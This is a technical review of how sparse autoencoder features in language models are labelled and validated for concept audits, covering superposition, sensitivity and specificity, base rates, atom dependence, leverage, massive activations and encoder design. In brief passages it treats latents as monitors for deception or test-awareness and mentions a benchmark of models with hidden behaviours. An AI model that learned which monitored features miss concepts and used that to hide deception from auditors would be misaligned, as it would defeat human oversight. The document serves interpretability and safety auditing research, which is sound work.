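# Validating Sparse-Dictionary Features for Concept Audits of AI Models

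## What a learned feature is and what an audit asks of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a learned direction, and many seem to correspond to something recognisable, such as a bridge, a bug in a program or a lie. If one part reliably tracks deception, or signs that a conversation is a test, a safety auditor could monitor it and learn something that the model's answers do not reveal. Whether that works depends on how an SAE builds its parts and how people name them.

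### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the list has 768 entries. Interpreting the entries one at a time has never worked well, because a single entry tends to rise for several unrelated things.

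*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) notes that the number of available directions grows exponentially if they can be slightly off perpendicular. Concepts represented this way interfere slightly with each other's readings, but the interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once.

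### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo this packing. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and produces a code $z$ with $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

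Each of the $n$ units, or latents, owns one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$, measures how well the result matches the latent's row, and adds the latent's own bias. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, so a latent fires when its score is positive. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i a_i$$

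Here $a_i$ is the latent's atom, one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the full set of atoms is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latent values and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting how hard. Unfortunately it also pushes down the values of latents that ought to be on. Gao and colleagues therefore drop the penalty and use a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

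$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The number of active latents per input (L0) is then $k$. Another rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as zeroing any score below the threshold and leaving the others unchanged. Gemma Scope, a set of public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

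These losses measure how accurately and sparsely the dictionary reconstructs activations, not whether its latents match concepts. With more atoms than dimensions, some atoms must be weighted sums of others (linear dependence), so one activation vector has many possible codes, and the encoder outputs only one of them. The reconstruction is also incomplete. When Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. The latents miss anything the model represents only in the unexplained remainder.

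For an audit, the most important detail in the formulas is that each latent has two sets of weights. The encoder row and the selection rule decide when the latent fires, and the atom gives only the direction it adds once it has fired. If $k$ is 2 and three latents score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the third doesn't fire, although it matches the input almost as well as the second. Latents with similar atoms can also fire on different things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports two latents, in a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, whose atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.759. One fires on "they" and the other on "he/she", and no input in a fresh sample activated both. Bal points out that a good match between an atom and a concept's direction describes only the decoder, and finds near-perfect matches whose latents never fire on the concept.

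### Where the labels come from

After training, latents are identified only by number. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what they share. Templeton and colleagues draw their examples from the top 20 passages. For one latent in their largest dictionary, essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

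Nobody can write descriptions by hand for millions of latents, so language models do it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, describes the standard pipeline. One model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description. A judge model then uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the latent. The description's detection score measures how well the judge does this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and has to identify those where the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

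Top passages can be unrepresentative even of the inputs on which a latent fires. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the median passage that activates the Golden Gate latent is irrelevant to the bridge on Anthropic's own rating scale. Templeton and colleagues had reported that the match loosens as activation weakens, and argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Even if they do, an auditor who treats any nonzero value as an alarm would still flag weakly activating passages that don't match the concept. Some newer protocols sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top passages plus five from each quartile of the latent's nonzero values. It tests the description on up to 50 firing passages and 50 random silent ones, and then on harder silent passages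 where a latent with a similar atom fires.

The other problem, which wider sampling does not solve, is that the labelling passages were selected because the latent fired on them. They can be used to estimate how often the concept is present when the latent fires, but not how often the latent fires when the concept is present, because passages where it missed the concept were left out. Templeton and colleagues conceded that they had trouble measuring the second rate rigorously. As a basic check, they fed in the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in various languages, and the latent fired strongly on each.

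Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity for thousands of latents. They show a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, have it write ten similar passages, and count how many make the latent fire. In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had labels scoring 0.9 or better. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations do not seem to explain the misses, because human raters called 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine activating passages. So about 6% of latents with excellent labels miss at least half of what they appear to detect. The figure could well be worse for audits, because the test left out latents that fired too seldom to supply 15 passages, and it measured each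 latent against its own examples, which are often narrower than an auditor's concept.

A latent can miss its concept for several reasons. In what researchers call absorption, a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its direction. Under TopK, which keeps only the $k$ most active latents, a latent can also be displaced by others that activate more strongly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which latents stayed active. One latent held the last of 128 places by a margin of 0.022, and after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content it dropped to rank 155 and was no longer active. Across their GPT-2 dictionaries, the sensitivity of rarer latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Tian and colleagues found the opposite tendency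 in Gemma Scope, where dictionaries with more active latents were slightly more sensitive. The tests differ (Huang and colleagues average a text's activation vectors into one before encoding it), and it isn't clear which result carries over to a typical audit. Both show that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee sensitivity.

### Two kinds of finding

A concept audit tests whether a model represents a named concept on some set of inputs, using the firing of latents as evidence. For example, *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, includes an SAE tool that runs the model on 50 prompts and keeps the 50 strongest latents at each token. The tool then filters out latents that look purely syntactic and tokens whose latents do not form a coherent group, and passes the rest, with their labels, to an auditing agent.

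An auditor can draw two conclusions from such a list, and they need different support. Concluding that a concept was present because its latent fired requires high specificity, meaning that the latent stays silent on nearly all inputs without the concept. (Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for the share of firings on which the concept is present, which statisticians call precision.) Concluding that the concept was absent because no latent for it fired requires high sensitivity. It also requires that the dictionary contain a latent for the concept and that no later step dropped that latent. In the AuditBench tool, a latent that ranks 51st at a token looks the same as one that never fired.

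How far to trust an alarm depends on a third number, the base rate $p$, which is the share of inputs that contain the concept. With sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$,

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{fired}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

In a hypothetical case, 100 of 100,000 texts contain the concept, and the latent fires on 80% of those texts and 0.5% of the others.

| | Latent fires | Latent silent | Total |
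|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Concept absent | about 500 | about 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | about 580 | about 99,420 | 100,000 |

In a collection of 100,000 texts, 100 of which contain the concept, a latent that detects 80 of the 100 and does not activate on 99.5% of the irrelevant texts raises about 580 alarms. Only 80 of those alarms, or 14%, are correct. On a validation set with equal numbers of texts with and without the concept, more than 99% of the same latent's alarms would be correct. For half the alarms in the full collection to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%. An auditor can lower the rate by counting only strong activations, but will then miss more real cases, as *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* observes about using a "code error" latent to shut a model down. The latent is still useful for triage, because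 an auditor can find 80 of the 100 cases by reading about 580 texts instead of 100,000.

The 20 misses are harder to deal with. A silent text is very likely free of the concept, but mostly because the concept is rare. Drawing 50 silent texts at random, as the labelling protocol above does, would turn up one of the 20 about 1% of the time. To find them, an auditor needs texts chosen because they contain the concept, without looking at the latent. Misses may also be correlated. If the concept occurs in three texts, the chance that the latent is silent on all three is under 1% when misses are independent, but 100% when all three use a phrasing that the latent never responds to.

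### Four questions about a latent

Before considering error rates, an auditor has to ask whether a feature's direction is the model's own or a by-product of the dictionary. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, roughly defines a true feature as a direction that encodes one reasonably clear quantity, plays a causal role in the model, and does not break down into simpler features. The training loss does not ensure any of these properties. Till argues that if two features often occur together, one latent for the pair can give a lower training loss than two separate ones, and the result may still look meaningful to a human reader. Outside synthetic tests, nobody has a list of true features to compare with, so the evidence is indirect. For instance, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a feature that reappears in separate training runs is less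 likely to be an accident of one of them.

The next question is whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present (sensitivity) and only then (specificity). Testing this requires inputs chosen to try to disprove the proposed interpretation. Templeton and colleagues did some of this by hand for a latent that fired on a misspelt variable in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on a division by zero, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but suspected that other latents cover other kinds.

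A latent can respond to a consistent pattern and still have the wrong label, so an auditor also has to check the label. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation covering every "stop" scored highly. A label can also be accurate but too vague to distinguish one latent from another. Among 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand, McCann found only 235 distinct labels; 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other, and 101 were called "plural nouns". Those latents come from two models and many layers, so some sharing is expected, and a single dictionary might have less of it. Still, "the deception feature fired" is a weaker claim if several latents could have that label.

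The last question is whether the model's behaviour depends on the latent. Firing shows only a correlation, so testing for dependence requires intervening, either by ablation (setting the latent to zero) or by steering (adding its atom to the activation vector). When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error latent to three times its maximum on a correct program, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they forced it strongly negative on a faulty program, the model printed the output the program would have given without the bug. But steering adds the atom by hand and skips the encoder, so a success does not show that the latent fires when it should. It also does not settle what a latent labelled "deception" means when it fires without steering. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can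 represent the concept of lying even if it never lies.

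## Linear dependence among atoms, measured in released dictionaries

A typical dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, so there are at least 23,808 linearly independent sets of weights for which the weighted sum of the atoms is zero. Adding any of these sets to a code leaves the reconstructed activation vector unchanged. This is a problem for an auditor only when reasonable codes for the same input differ on the latent being audited, which sometimes happens.

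### Four atoms in three dimensions

A toy dictionary shows both ways it can go wrong:

$$a_1=(1,0,0),\quad a_2=(0,1,0),\quad a_3=(0,0,1),\quad a_4=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0)$$

Suppose the model represents one concept along $a_1$ and another along $a_2$, and both are present at strength 1. The activation vector is $(1,1,0)$, which the dictionary can reconstruct exactly as either $a_1+a_2$ or $\sqrt2\,a_4$. The latent values sum to 2 in the first code and 1.41 in the second, so an L1 penalty favours the second. Latent 1 is then inactive although its concept is present, and the miss can't be detected from the loss because the reconstruction error is zero.

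Now suppose $a_4$ stands for a separate concept and the model represents only that one, at strength 1. The activation vector is about $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$. If latent 1's encoder row points along $a_1$, the latent scores 0.71 and gives a false alarm unless its bias or threshold keeps it from firing.

The vector $(1,1,0)$ is the same whether the model combined two concepts or expressed one concept at strength 1.41, so we need further evidence about the model to tell which atoms are true features.

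### When a sparse code is unique

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. In the toy dictionary, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_4$ are dependent and no two atoms are, so the spark is 3. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that if a code has fewer than spark/2 active atoms, every other code for the same vector has more. If two different codes rebuild the same vector, their difference is a combination of atoms that adds up to zero, so together they must use at least as many atoms as the spark. If one uses fewer than half that many, the other must use more than half.

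Finding the spark of a large dictionary takes an infeasible search. Mutual coherence, written $\mu$, is much easier to compute: it is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two different atoms (0.71 in the toy case). The spark is at least $1+1/\mu$, so a code with $k$ active atoms is certainly the unique sparsest one if

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1\mu\right)$$

Coherence can't be arbitrarily low in a crowded space. The Welch bound, which Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use as a starting point, gives the minimum for $F$ atoms of length 1 in $d$ dimensions:

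$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}}$$

For 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, this lower bound on coherence is 0.0355, so even with an ideal arrangement of atoms, the coherence condition can guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active atoms. If the atoms pointed in random directions, the closest of their 302 million pairs would have a cosine of about 0.21, and the guarantee would cover two active atoms. A single pair with a cosine of 0.9 in the dictionary reduces the guarantee to one active atom. The public SAEs discussed below typically have 50 or 64 active latents.

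This is less serious than it sounds, because the condition has to hold even for the worst possible set of atoms, where all the overlaps have the same sign. Borobia and colleagues prove worst-case and typical-case results for a simple decoder that calls an atom active if its inner product with the input is above ½. With $k$ atoms active at strength 1 and no noise, the decoder always works if $k\mu<\tfrac12$. But if the atoms and the active set are random, the overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/d}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 14 active atoms in 768 dimensions, the typical interference on one inner product is about 0.14, whereas the worst case at a coherence of 0.21 is 2.9.

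*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that typical recovery can go well beyond what the coherence condition guarantees. The experiment used 768-dimensional data generated from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time. For a dictionary of that shape, the coherence condition can guarantee recovery of at most 15. The best SAE rebuilt the data almost perfectly, and separately trained copies agreed on nearly all the active latents (the overlap between their active sets was 0.997 out of 1), so the codes were unique for practical purposes. This result may not carry over to language models, because the experiment's directions and combinations were random and a language model's are not.

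### Atoms that compete for the same input

Linear dependence causes the most problems when the atoms involved are active together. On an input with only the first concept, the toy activation vector is $(1,0,0)$. Rebuilding it as $\sqrt2\,a_4-a_2$ would require a negative coefficient, which ordinary ReLU and TopK codes don't allow. Latent 1 becomes ambiguous only when the second concept is also present. If the first concept were deception and the second were legal language, the deception latent might be reliable on most texts but miss deception in contracts. An auditor who validated it only on everyday conversation would not discover this failure.

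The standard test computes the smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, of the matrix $A_S$ whose columns are the atoms active together on one input. This value is the length of the shortest vector that can be made by combining those atoms with weights whose squares sum to 1. If it is zero, the atoms are linearly dependent. If it is small but nonzero, an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the activation vector can cause an error as large as $\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}$ in the code.

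For two atoms with cosine $c$, $\sigma_{\min}=\sqrt{1-c}$. At a cosine of 0.95 that is 0.22, so errors can grow by a factor of up to 4.5. If both latents should read 1.0, a disturbance of size 0.2 along the difference between the atoms changes the readings to 1.63 and 0.37. A disturbance of size 0.32, about 16% of the vector's length, changes them to 2 and 0, so one latent reads 0 even though its concept is present at full strength. Disturbances in other directions have much less effect, so 4.5 is the maximum rather than a typical value.

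Checking pairs of atoms isn't enough, though. No two of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_4$ have a cosine above 0.71, but the three together are linearly dependent, with a smallest singular value of zero.

Atoms can also be confused with each other without ever firing together, because two rival codes for the same input may use different atoms. The Pythia-160M latents for "they" and "he/she" have similar atoms but never fired on the same input, so neither could take part of the other's value, but an encoder could still pick the wrong one. Nelson and colleagues therefore place their condition on the union of any two active sets that occur in the data. They prove that separate training runs will arrive at nearly the same codes if the atoms in these unions are close enough to perpendicular, the reconstruction error is low, and the concepts occur in varied enough combinations. They also prove that there are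 dictionaries for which fixing every atom still leaves the codes undetermined, but whether a trained dictionary is one of these has to be measured.

To measure it, they take the $2k$ highest-scoring latents on an input as the set $S$ and compute

$$\mathcal R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i(\lambda_i-1)^2=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos^2(a_i,a_j)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the squared singular values of $A_S$. The second form is easier to read: for each atom, add up its squared cosines with the others in the set, then average over the atoms. With $k=40$ and 768 dimensions, random directions would give about 79/768, or 0.103. Nelson and colleagues found 0.183 for an ordinary TopK dictionary trained on Pythia-160M. The atoms that compete in a real dictionary therefore overlap nearly twice as much as random ones.

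Adding a training penalty on $\mathcal R$ to a variant of TopK that allows negative values, which had also scored 0.183, lowered the figure to 0.114. With codes computed by orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower search that uses the trained dictionary but not its encoder, the overlap between separate runs rose from 0.398 to 0.472. Better-separated atoms made the codes easier to recover in principle, but the SAE's own encoder did not benefit, and the overlap between its codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526.

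$\mathcal R$ has a weakness as an audit check because it is an average, so one pair with a cosine of 0.95 in a set of 80 adds only 0.023 to it. An auditor who cares about one latent should compute $\sigma_{\min}$ for the sets that contain it, on inputs chosen because the concept is present, whether or not the latent fires.

### Leverage in 40 released matrices

Tests on co-active atoms need the model and a body of text. Borobia and colleagues instead measured a property of the decoder matrix alone, which takes seconds per dictionary. If $A$ has the atoms as its columns, each scaled to length 1, the leverage of atom $i$ is

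$$h_i=a_i^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}a_i$$

Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how hard the atom is to replace. Of all the weights $w$ that build $a_i$ out of the other atoms, those with the smallest norm satisfy $\lVert w\rVert^2=h_i/(1-h_i)$. In the toy dictionary, $a_3$ has a leverage of 1 because no other atom has a component in the third dimension. Atoms $a_1$ and $a_2$ have 0.75, and $a_4$ has 0.5. Building $a_4$ takes weights of 0.71 on $a_1$ and on $a_2$. Their squares sum to 1, which matches the formula.

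All the leverages in a dictionary add up to $d$, so the average is $d/F$ whatever the dictionary has learned, and only the spread is informative. Borobia and colleagues summarise it as

$$R=\frac{d}{F(F-d)}\left(\sum_i\frac1{h_i}-F\right)$$

$R$ is 1 when every atom has the same leverage and rises as leverage becomes uneven. A linear probe that reads one atom's strength always picks up some cross-talk from the other atoms. $R$ measures the least average squared cross-talk a dictionary allows, relative to the theoretical minimum for its size. For the toy dictionary, $R$ is 1.25.

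The paper reports $R$ for 40 released matrices. Its text incorrectly calls all 40 published sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to its abstract and results table, 24 are SAE decoders: 11 for Alibaba's Qwen models, three for Pythia-160M and ten for SmolLM2-135M. The other 16 are weight matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M that carry the output of its neurons back to the activation vector, and they were not trained as dictionaries. The main result still holds, because the highest and lowest scores both belong to SAEs.

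| Matrices | Number | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| SAE decoders, trained models | 24 | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| SAE decoders, randomly initialised SmolLM2 | 10 | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| Random directions, same shapes | 7 | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |

Every SAE decoder allows more cross-talk than random directions of the same shape, by between about 0.5% and 20%. The middle row covers ten SAEs that are not among the 40. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained them with the same recipe and data as the ten ordinary SmolLM2 dictionaries, but on a copy of the model with random weights. In all ten layers the ordinary dictionary was more uneven than its random-weight counterpart, with scores from 1.0105 to 1.1351. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess comes from what the model has learned and not from fitting an SAE. That seems right for most layers, although it rests on one pair of models. At layer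 3, where the ordinary dictionary scores only 1.0105, fitting could account for a fair part of the excess.

Making a dictionary wider hardly changed the score. Among the Pythia-160M dictionaries, $R$ was 1.067 with about 4,000 atoms and 1.073 with about 65,000. The layer mattered far more. For Qwen3-8B, $R$ was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. If the atoms in one dictionary are badly crowded, trying another layer might help more than trying a larger dictionary.

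$R$ is not enough to validate a latent. Borobia and colleagues give the counterexample themselves: a dictionary made of several copies of the same perpendicular directions scores a perfect 1, although no method could tell the copies apart. Dead latents, which never fire, also affect the score. Leverage also allows an atom to be rebuilt from thousands of others at once, which no sparse code would do. Unequal leverage is a sign that atoms crowd together in some parts of the space, but activation data is needed to find out whether the crowded atoms compete.

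### One concept spread over many atoms

Some crowding arises because a concept doesn't fit on a single direction. In Mistral-7B, the activation vectors for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and moving a vector around the ring changes which month the model predicts. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked at how an ordinary SAE handles the ring. They selected 77 latents that responded to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the group's total activation.

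If only one latent may be active for each point on the ring, each atom can cover only the points near it, so reconstructing the ring more accurately takes more atoms, spaced closer together. With 12 evenly spaced atoms, neighbours are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.87; with 24, the cosine is 0.97. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that, for a concept that fills $m$ dimensions with at most $k<m$ latents active, the number of atoms needed to reach an error $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(m-k)/k}$.

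Under an L1 penalty, the incentive to add a linearly dependent atom remains even when enough latents can be active. The atoms $a_1$ and $a_2$ can rebuild every vector in the plane they span, but the penalty shrinks each latent value by $\lambda$, so on an input like $(1,1,0)$ they leave an error of $\lambda$ in both coordinates. That error points along $a_4$ and has length $1.41\lambda$, which exceeds the penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation on a new atom, so adding $a_4$ lowers the loss. The proof assumes an L1 penalty and the best possible code for each input, and does not extend to TopK.

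The risk for an audit is that the latent with the obvious label covers only one part of the concept. Its misses would then cluster on inputs that a neighbouring latent covers.

Dalili and Mahdavi propose replacing single atoms with small groups of directions, each group spanning a subspace. The encoder chooses a few groups per input, and an extra penalty removes unneeded directions from each group. An auditor could check whether the month group is active and use its coordinates to identify the month. In Mistral-7B, they selected eight groups, two of which supplied 67% of the eight groups' activity over month names, and one of those two held the full ring of months. Tests on GPT-2 showed less absorption in families of concepts but worse reconstruction. Coherence is still a problem for the method, because the analysis assumes the familiar condition $s<\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$, now with $s$ active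 groups and $\mu$ measured between subspaces.

### A dominant direction with many reconstructions

A more extreme case comes from massive activations, enormous values that some models produce in a few entries of the activation vector at certain tokens, often the first one. They can make nearly all the variation in the activation vectors lie along a single direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten models.

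One atom along the dominant direction could reconstruct it, and so could two atoms such as $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. Their sum is $(1,0)$ because the second coordinates cancel. TopK limits the number of active latents but not the size of their values, so it does not favour the single atom when there are slots to spare. Each training run ends up with its own set of partly aligned atoms, which the paper calls tiles. The paper counts 38 to 106 tiles per model, about 1% of the live latents.

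Tiles are particularly misleading under ablation. Setting the first atom's latent to zero removes half of the dominant component, but it also leaves the second atom's $-0.87$, scaled by a very large activation, uncancelled. The output gets much worse, so the latent looks important. In the four models where the two effects were measured separately, the broken cancellation alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. An auditor who picks latents by ablation effect could fill the shortlist with tiles.

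The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Most of what an auditor would want to read is presumably outside that direction.

Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK remedies this problem by favoring a single aligned atom. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 latents that recur across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Removing the dominant component before training and adding it back afterwards also works. With a dictionary someone else has trained, an auditor can compute the squared cosine between a latent's atom and the dominant direction. Tiles have values starting at 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, while the rare atoms above 0.6 recur in every run. Some models don't need this check. In Gemma-2-2B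 and Gemma-2-9B, where the direction is less dominant, the latents with the largest effects recurred more often than average.

### Encoders that let atoms explain each other away

The false alarm in the toy example happened because latent 1 scored the input as if $a_4$ didn't exist. The missing step is called explaining away, which Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* with a standard example from statistics. A wet lawn could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, it probably rained, and the sprinkler becomes less likely even though the lawn is just as wet.

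An encoder row can imitate this by giving the roof a negative weight in the sprinkler's score, but that weight is fixed. Once the roof is wet enough to make rain certain, a wetter roof should make no difference, yet the row still lowers the score. More generally, Vafaii and colleagues prove that in a model where concepts are independently on or off and the noise is Gaussian, no single weighted sum followed by a fixed function can give the exact probability of a latent whose atom partly overlaps another. This covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, including those in Gemma Scope.

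The proof does not cover TopK, because whether a latent fires depends partly on how other latents rank. But those latents can suppress it only by outranking it, and they don't subtract the part of the input to which both respond. For example, when the toy dictionary receives the input $a_4$ with $k=2$, the second slot goes to $a_1$ or $a_2$, with an activation of 0.71.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) turns matching pursuit, an older algorithm, into an SAE encoder that removes the shared evidence. It picks the atom that best matches the input, subtracts that atom's contribution, and scores all the atoms again on what is left. This competition removes false alarms when the right atom wins. On the input $a_4$, it picks $a_4$ and nothing remains, so latent 1 correctly stays silent. But it can create misses when the wrong atom wins. On $(1,1,0)$ it also picks $a_4$,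 so if the model really combined the first two concepts, the encoder still misses them. With unequal strengths, it can also give misleading values. For $(1, 0.8, 0)$, it gives latent 4 a value of 1.27 and then latent 1 a value of 0.1, although the first concept's true strength is 1.

Results on real models are mixed. Vafaii and colleagues built an SAE with no separate encoder, in which overlapping latents repeatedly suppress one another until the code settles. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 524,000 latents, the best single latent for a concept classified texts with an average accuracy of 78.9%, against 77.4% for Gemma Scope. The SAE also scored higher at changing one attribute of the model's output without disturbing others (0.827 against 0.756). The design also changes how the atoms are learned, so these gains can't be attributed to the encoding method alone. Nelson and colleagues tried a five-step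 encoder. On their synthetic data it raised the overlap between separate runs from 0.487 to 0.997, but on Pythia-160M it lowered the overlap from 0.526 to 0.375, despite a smaller reconstruction error. They attribute the drop to the training procedure, since the encoder is clearly expressive enough.

An auditor with an existing dictionary can still recompute the codes for a few important inputs with matching pursuit and check whether the latent's reading changes. If it does, the reading depends on the encoder as well as on the model. The auditor can't tell from the disagreement alone which code is right, and would need to test inputs where the answer is known independently.

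## Correlated concepts in synthetic tests

Synthetic data let researchers test an SAE against features they already know. A researcher chooses a set of feature directions, adds them in random combinations to make artificial activation vectors, trains an SAE on those vectors, and compares its atoms with the original directions. When features tend to occur together, the atoms can point in the wrong directions even if the SAE reconstructs the vectors very well.

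### Features that never occur apart

Suppose two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are always present together and always equally strong. Every activation vector then contains some multiple of $f_1+f_2$, as it would if the model had a single feature in that direction. No method can distinguish the two cases using these data, however large the sample. If the strengths vary separately, the vectors spread over a plane, and assumptions about how the strengths vary might help recover $f_1$ and $f_2$. Sparsity doesn't help, because both features are always present and many other pairs of directions would also reconstruct the vectors with two active latents.

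Mathematicians have found conditions under which combinations of atoms vary enough to determine the dictionary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) uses the singleton intersection property, which requires that the combinations containing a given atom have no other atom in common. Together with enough samples and a condition on the dictionary, this guarantees a unique dictionary. Two atoms that always occur together violate the property. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) proves that a dictionary is recoverable if every three atoms occur together in at least a small share of the samples. It also gives an example where every pair occurs together but the data still don't determine the dictionary. Adding relatively few samples with random combinations restores uniqueness. These two results assume strengths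 that are negative as often as positive, which is not true of ordinary SAE latents.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an SAE can also fail even when the data determine the right answer, because accurate reconstruction alone does not single out that answer.

### One latent for two features

The smallest example has two perpendicular features of length 1. The first occurs alone with probability $p_1$, both occur together with probability $p_{12}$, and the second never occurs alone. The SAE has one latent, no biases, and tied weights, meaning that the encoder row equals the atom. Let the atom lie at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$:

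$$a=\cos\theta\,f_1+\sin\theta\,f_2$$

The latent's value on an input $x$ is $a\cdot x$, so the squared reconstruction error is $\lVert x\rVert^2-(a\cdot x)^2$. For $x=f_1$ this is $1-\cos^2\theta=\sin^2\theta$. For $x=f_1+f_2$ it is $2-(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2=1-\sin2\theta$. The expected loss is therefore

$$L(\theta)=p_1\sin^2\theta+p_{12}(1-\sin2\theta)$$

The first term is smallest at 0° and the second at 45°. The slope is

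$$L'(\theta)=p_1\sin2\theta-2p_{12}\cos2\theta$$

At $\theta=0$, where the atom matches $f_1$ perfectly, the slope is $-2p_{12}$. Tilting the atom towards $f_2$ therefore lowers the loss if the two ever occur together. The minimum is where

$$\tan2\theta=\frac{2p_{12}}{p_1}$$

If the two cases are equally likely, the atom is 31.7° from $f_1$, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to $f_1$ and a projection of 0.53 on $f_2$. With both probabilities at 0.4, this tilt cuts the loss from 0.40 to 0.15. The angle is only 6.3° if $f_1$ occurs alone nine times as often as with $f_2$. As $p_1$ shrinks to zero, the angle approaches 45°, the inseparable case above.

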